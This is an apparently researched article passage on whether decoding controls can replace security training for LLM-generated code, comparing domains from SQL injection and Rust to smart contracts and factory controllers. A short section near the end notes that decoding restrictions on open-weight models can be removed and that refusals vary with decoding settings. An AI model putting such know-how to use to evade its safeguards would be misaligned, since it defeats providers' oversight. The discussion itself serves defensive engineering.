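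Decoding rules are easier to change than trained weights. A developer who learns that a function is dangerous can add a rule against it the same day, and remove the rule if it breaks sound code. UltraEdit can alter weights in under two minutes, but its effect on HumanEval shows why a team would have to retest the whole model before using it. SafeEdit's additional training took hours. A team that switches to a new model usually has to repeat the training. It can keep its scanner rules, although the new model may respond differently to the scanner's alerts.

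Decoding controls are also easier to remove than security training. Someone who runs an open-weight model can remove them by loading the same weights in software that doesn't apply them. The effects of security training stay in the weights when people copy them, but a determined user can train them away or go back to the version released before that training. An organisation that wants to protect all its developers can run the model on its own server and control both the weights and the decoding.

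### Are newer models more secure by default?

Veracode's *GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) suggests that developers have made little progress in training new models to write secure code, so users may still need decoding controls or further security training. In its summer 2026 tests, models chose the secure implementation in 56% of tasks on average, compared with 55% in its first report. GPT-5.5 led with 68%, below the previous year's best score of 72%. Over the whole series of tests, models that reason before answering averaged 56%, and other models averaged 51%.

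Veracode sells security tools, so it benefits if AI-generated code looks risky, and it used its own scanner to grade the programs. It checked whether they compiled but not whether they worked. Each model completed 80 short functions without seeing the rest of the application. The drop from 72% to 68% is only about three tasks and could easily be chance.

The average also hides a wide split between four types of flaw:

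| Weakness | Secure programs, average over all models tested |
|---|---|
| Broken or risky encryption | 87% |
| SQL injection | 83% |
| Cross-site scripting | 15% |
| Log injection | 12% |

The average over these four types will stay low as long as models fail at the last two, and testing different weaknesses would have given a very different figure. Veracode attributes those failures to an "architectural limitation", saying that the model can't tell from a single function whether a variable contains text from a user. But that limitation comes partly from the test, since a coding agent can read the surrounding files. Lee and colleagues report that tuning substantially reduced cross-site scripting, so training can probably improve results in at least some of these cases.

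Recent closed models do better in tests that run the code. In *SPLASH*, working programs from Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were insecure far less often than those from older open-weight models, but the models differ greatly in size and the comparison doesn't measure a trend over time. Veracode's latest tests include neither of these closed models, so they can't show whether the newest generation has improved on the flaws where earlier ones did worst.

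## Which safety properties decoding can enforce in different kinds of software

Whether a decoding control can stand in for security training depends on the property it has to protect and the kind of software. It can do so only if three things are true:

1. The model writes a safe program for the task at least some of the time.
2. A check exists that separates safe programs from unsafe ones in this kind of software.
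3. Whoever relies on the program being safe controls the decoder.

All three can be true of `find_user`. With the invented probabilities used earlier, the model writes a secure query about a third of the time. A short rule detects queries built by joining strings, and a company that hosts the model can apply it to every request. If developers also generate code elsewhere, the company can scan all code before merging it.

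Selection works only if the model writes a safe program within a handful of samples. Constrained decoding can produce safe programs that the model would otherwise write more rarely, if someone can express the requirement as text, a grammar or types. The *SPLASH* results showed that the task usually matters more than the choice of model.

### Injection and memory errors

Decoding controls are well suited to preventing injection because placeholders are appropriate in almost any database query, so a developer can write one rule requiring them and test finished programs with hostile inputs.

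An analysis tool still has to find the flaw in the code it is given. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (Morkonda, Selim and Assal, 2026) tested seven older coding assistants on 81 Python prompts that invite 12 types of weakness. CodeQL found no instances of six of those types, so the study used GPT-4o to look for them instead. One of the six was SQL injection. CodeQL has queries for it, but may have found none because a short snippet often contains no path from outside input to the database.

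A developer can compile a C program with extra checks that stop it when it reads or writes outside an array, but these checks catch only errors that the test inputs trigger. Generating Rust instead gives a stronger guarantee, because Rust's compiler rejects code that could corrupt memory unless the programmer marks it `unsafe`. Blocking this keyword during decoding and then compiling the code as usual therefore rules out nearly all memory corruption in the generated code, for every input. An index outside an array then stops the program instead of overwriting other data. The program's libraries may still contain unsafe code, and a crash can itself be a security problem.

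### Rules that exist only in the specification

The backend of a web application, the part that runs on the server, has to enforce rules about who may do what and how often. These rules differ between applications, and a program often breaks them by omitting a check, which leaves no dangerous line for an analyser to flag.

In Flood's tests for IOActive, models rarely added such a check unasked. Rate limiting caps how many requests a user can send in a given time, and his detectors found no adequate limit in 98.8% of 81 programs. Those programs came from only three prompts, each given to 27 models and coding tools. He kept security terms out of all his prompts, so the figure doesn't show that models can't write a rate limit. The detectors also checked only the code, so they would miss a limit set in a gateway in front of the application, where many companies put it. His 96.3% rate for insecure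 authentication comes from four prompts, and another passage of the study gives the rate as 50%.

Generating many programs and selecting one with a login limit would be a poor remedy. If each program had a 1 in 81 chance of including a limit, a user would need about 240 samples for a 95% chance of seeing one. And if the check wrongly accepted 5% of the programs without a limit, only one in five accepted programs would have one. Asking for the limit in the prompt takes much less computation. A detector can then confirm that the limit exists, but someone still has to decide whether five login attempts a minute suits the application, and whether the limit should apply to each account or each network address.

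*Security Analysis of LLM-Generated Web API Backends* (Khan, 2026), a master's thesis at the University of Turku, examined 75 complete backends. GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each wrote five backends for each of five tasks: login, role-based access control, file upload, payments and webhooks (messages that one service sends to another when something happens).

Bandit and Semgrep raised alerts on 61 of the 75 backends. About a third of the alerts were false, and most of the rest concerned passwords written into the code or configuration settings. Khan then read and attacked 30 of the backends by hand and found flaws in 22. This proportion can't be used as an estimate for all 75, because for each task Khan had picked the three backends with the fewest tool findings and the three with the most. Some backends that had passed every automated check failed the manual attacks.

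In the access-control task, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2 wrote registration functions that accepted a role from the new user. Anyone could become an administrator by sending:

```json
{"username": "eve", "password": "example", "role": "admin"}
```

The code validated this request only by checking that "admin" was an existing role. In a payment backend, GPT-5.2 wrote code that checked whether an order was already paid and then charged the customer, without locking the order in between. Two simultaneous requests could both pass the check and charge the customer twice.

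A developer who has thought of these attacks can turn them into tests. One test registers a user with the role "admin" and confirms that the account has ordinary rights. Another sends several payments for an order at once and counts the charges. This second test needs many repetitions, since the requests may miss the vulnerable moment by chance. Best-of-n selection or a repair loop can then use the results.

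Automated tests may also fail to reach the code that matters. In Khan's access-control task, only an administrator could create users, so the automated attack tool never got an account and couldn't test anything behind the login. Checking only that a program runs is even weaker. All 25 of DeepSeek's backends started without changes, yet DeepSeek had the most confirmed flaws in each of the static, dynamic and manual tests.

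### Containers, pipelines and cloud settings

Much of the code that deploys software consists of settings. A container packages a program with what it needs to run, and a pipeline automatically builds, tests and releases it. Flood's detectors flagged 70.2% of 810 container configurations (30 prompts) and 63.9% of 675 pipeline definitions (25 prompts). Both rates come from more prompts than the one for rate limiting, but they have the same limits because the detectors are static and the prompts never asked for the protections.

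Within the container figure, the detectors flagged 396 of 405 Dockerfiles, which hold the instructions for building containers, but only about 43% of the other container configurations. The 98% rate for Dockerfiles suggests that the detectors check for something models seldom add by default. For example, a container's program runs with administrator rights unless the Dockerfile or the base image it builds on specifies another user.

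A missing security setting is easier to fix than a missing permission check in a backend, because a template or schema can require the setting. For example, Kubernetes, a system for running containers, accepts settings in JSON, so a JSON schema can require the field `runAsNonRoot` and allow only the value `true`, which prevents the container from starting with administrator rights. Where the provider supports it, users of closed models can apply such a schema through structured outputs to control the security setting itself, not just the format around a program.

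The right value, however, depends on where the software will run. A tool that monitors the whole machine may need rights that a web server should never have. Khan accepted some warnings about servers open to all network addresses because the backends ran inside containers. When models acted on the same kind of alert on *BaxBench*, they cut their servers off from users. A scanner reading one file can't detect whether a firewall protects the machine, so the team that runs the system has to supply that information, either by choosing the schema for each deployment or by filtering the scanner's rules.

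### Smart contracts

Anyone can call a smart contract, and its code normally can't change after deployment. Accepting a flawed contract can therefore cause a permanent loss of money, so returning no program is often better than returning a doubtful one.

*Evaluating the Vulnerability Landscape of LLM-Generated Smart Contracts* (Do, Sohrabi and Ul Hassan, 2026) separates well-known flaws from logic flaws, where the code runs exactly as written but the design is wrong. Analysers can look for well-known flaws such as reentrancy, in which an attacker calls a contract again before it has updated its records. An unsafe pricing formula is a logic flaw, and recognising it requires knowing what the contract is for.

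Even for well-known flaws, published rates differ widely. Do and colleagues ran the analyser Slither on 1,033 contracts written in Solidity, the main language for smart contracts. Slither raised a security alert on 47.4% of the contracts from GPT-4.1, 53.2% from Gemini 2.5 and over 75% from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Flood's detectors flagged 1 of 297 Solidity files.

The difference probably comes from the tests. Do and colleagues counted every alert of low severity or above and derived their prompts from contracts chosen because they were vulnerable. Flood used 11 prompts, and the only flaw his detectors found was an integer overflow, which Solidity has blocked by default since version 0.8. Neither study attacked the contracts to confirm the results.

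Contract length also affects the number of alerts. Claude's contracts averaged 222 lines and GPT-4.1's 33, so an analyser has far more code to flag in Claude's. Choosing the contract with the fewest alerts would tend to favour short ones, which may be short because checks are missing. *Beyond Code Similarity* (Salzano, Scalabrino and colleagues, 2025) found that generated contracts were simpler than real ones, often because the models had left out validation. Only 20% to 26% of the code that models wrote without examples behaved identically to the original in tests.

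Known patterns can guide decoding, as when Storhaug and colleagues blocked a learned label for vulnerable lines, but logic flaws need a description of the intended behaviour. Delvecchio, Fantazzini and colleagues (2026), in *SolBehave*, used existing contracts as that description. They removed the function bodies from 250 real contracts, had seven open-weight models rewrite them, and compared the results with the originals in three ways:

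- A fuzzer, which generates large numbers of inputs, searched each function for one on which the two versions differed.
- The researchers replayed the transactions that real users had sent to the original.
- They ran new sequences of calls based on the order in which users are meant to call the functions.

Only 31.4% of the function bodies that compiled were equivalent to the original under fuzzing. For six of the seven models, 13% to 44% of the contracts that compiled behaved differently on the new sequences. For the seventh, Gemma-4-31B, the share was below 3%.

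The new sequences matter because some flaws appear only after several calls. In an example from the study, a rewritten vault contract no longer checks that a withdrawal doesn't exceed the balance. The missing check has an effect only after someone has initialised the vault, so a test that calls only the withdrawal function never exposes it.

A developer writing a new contract has no original to compare it with, but can write down properties that must always hold, such as that the vault never pays a user more than their balance. A fuzzer can then search for a sequence of calls that breaks one of these properties. A selector can reject every candidate in which the fuzzer finds a violation, but it can't detect violations of properties that nobody wrote down. Omissions are common in generated contracts. In *SmartEval* (Goel, Capponi and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o-mini wrote 9,000 contracts from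 descriptions, and missing logic was the most frequent problem among the weaker ones, at 35.3%.

### Factory controllers

Programmable logic controllers (PLCs) run machines such as conveyors and robot grippers. They repeat a short cycle, called a scan: read the sensors, run the program, and update the motors and valves. Engineers already have formal tools for checking PLC programs. According to *ESBMC-Arduino* (2026), PLCverif, a verifier from the physics laboratory CERN, has been in production use since 2019 and offers ready-made patterns for stating requirements. Such a tool can prove, for example, that a program never switches on two conflicting outputs at the same time.

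Selection and repair work fairly well when the expected outputs are clear. *Compilation Is Not Correctness* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared generated programs with reference programs after every scan on 301 tasks. Across eight models and four generation methods, 84% of the programs compiled but only 72% matched the reference throughout. Generating several candidates, repairing compile errors and selecting with model-written tests raised the success rate from 74.6% to 83.3%. More than five candidates brought no further gain.

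The timing of the check also matters. One program written by GPT-4o was supposed to shift a row of four bits by one place, but it copied the new bit into all four. A later reset made the outputs correct again. Comparing only the final outputs would have missed 98 of 157 faulty programs. On a real machine, an output that is wrong for a fraction of a second can still move a part at the wrong time.

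Writing correct properties for a formal proof is hard. In *SemaPLC*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had engineers audit an existing benchmark of 117 tasks and found defects in the checks for 43 of them. Their system combines a review against the specification, compilation and live tests, and any edit invalidates the earlier results. On average, 72.6% of its programs passed the formal check, compared with 63.9% for the best earlier method. A program needed to satisfy only 80% of the properties to pass, but a user who relies on a safety property such as an emergency stop would need to require 100%.

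A machine's safety also depends on physical responses outside the program. *PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) connects generated programs to a simulated plant. In one example, the program tells a gripper to close, waits a fixed time and raises the lift. The commands are in the right order, but if the gripper closes more slowly than expected, the lift goes up without the part.

GPT-5.5 completed about 84% of the easy cases but 24.5% of the hard ones, in which separate jobs share equipment. It broke a safety rule in 65% of the hard motion-control cases and 32% of the hard cases that involved transporting parts. Four methods that add checking and repair did not consistently improve results, although Kim and colleagues had to adapt them and limit their computing budgets. Nobody has validated the simulator against physical equipment, so these rates may not apply to real machines.

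One of those methods, Agents4PLC, produced a program that satisfied all the formal properties the method had generated but still got stuck. The program waited to release the part until the receiving machine confirmed it had the part, but the receiver could confirm only after the release. Those properties contained the same misunderstanding, so the check missed the error. Sampling more programs against them would have favoured the same mistake. Someone other than the model that wrote the code should therefore write the properties, or test the program on a plant model that engineers trust.

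### Code for cars and aircraft

Developers of critical software in vehicles and aircraft often have to follow a coding standard such as MISRA, which restricts the use of C and C++. *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) used the analyser PC-lint Plus to check code written by several models and found that it did not reliably follow MISRA C++:2008. Those models are now old, but the mix of rules still shows where decoding can help.

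Some rules concern particular words or constructs. The 2008 standard forbids a program to request heap memory while it runs. A decoder can block `new` and `malloc`, the usual ways to do this, but `std::vector`, a common list type, requests heap memory without either word appearing in the program. Other rules depend on how data moves through the program or on agreement between files. To enforce those, an analyser has to check the finished code and the model has to regenerate what fails.

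A braking function can obey every rule in the MISRA standard and still apply the brakes too late. *Survey of GenAI for Automotive Software Development* (2025) describes an approach that turns written requirements into a model in the engineering tool Simulink, and then turns the model into C. Engineers can simulate the model before anyone relies on the code.

### Requests for harmful software

In all these cases, the user wants safe software. Someone who asks for a harmful program presents a different problem, because the code doesn't show what the user intends to do with it. The same code for encrypting every file in a folder and deleting the originals could protect a traveller's laptop or hold a hospital's records for ransom, so no grammar, type checker or analyser can distinguish the two uses. A scanner may detect known malware, but a security researcher can have a legitimate reason to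 request it.

Control of the decoder matters here as well, because someone running an open-weight model can remove the decoding restrictions meant to stop them. A company that hosts the model can train it to refuse, limit access to some capabilities and look for patterns of misuse across an account. These measures rely on the conversation and the user's history as well as the code. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Secure Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* that refusal behaviour can vary with decoding settings, so a provider needs to test refusals under the settings it uses.

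### The domains compared

| Property | Who or what can check it | Control that helps | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| No injection | analyser rules, tests with hostile inputs | required or forbidden text, selection, regeneration | training to make the safe form the default |
| No memory corruption | compiler of a memory-safe language; tests with memory checks for C | blocking `unsafe`, then compiling | review of libraries and existing C code |
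| Authorisation, rate limits, business rules | tests that people derive from the specification | a prompt that states the rule, then selection or repair | deciding on the rules and attacking the result by hand |
| Container, pipeline and cloud settings | schemas, configuration scanners | fixed values in a schema | knowledge of the deployment |
| Known smart-contract flaws | analysers such as Slither, fuzzers | selection, regeneration | independent audit before deployment |
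| Intended behaviour of a smart contract | fuzzer or prover with stated properties | rejecting candidates that break a property | a complete list of properties |
| Safe control of machines | formal verifier, simulated plant | selection and repair with tests at every scan | independently written properties, trials on real equipment |
| Coding standards for cars and aircraft | specialised analysers | blocked constructs, regeneration after alerts | review of whether the program does the right thing |
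| No harmful intent | nobody, from the code alone | none | refusal training, access rules, monitoring |
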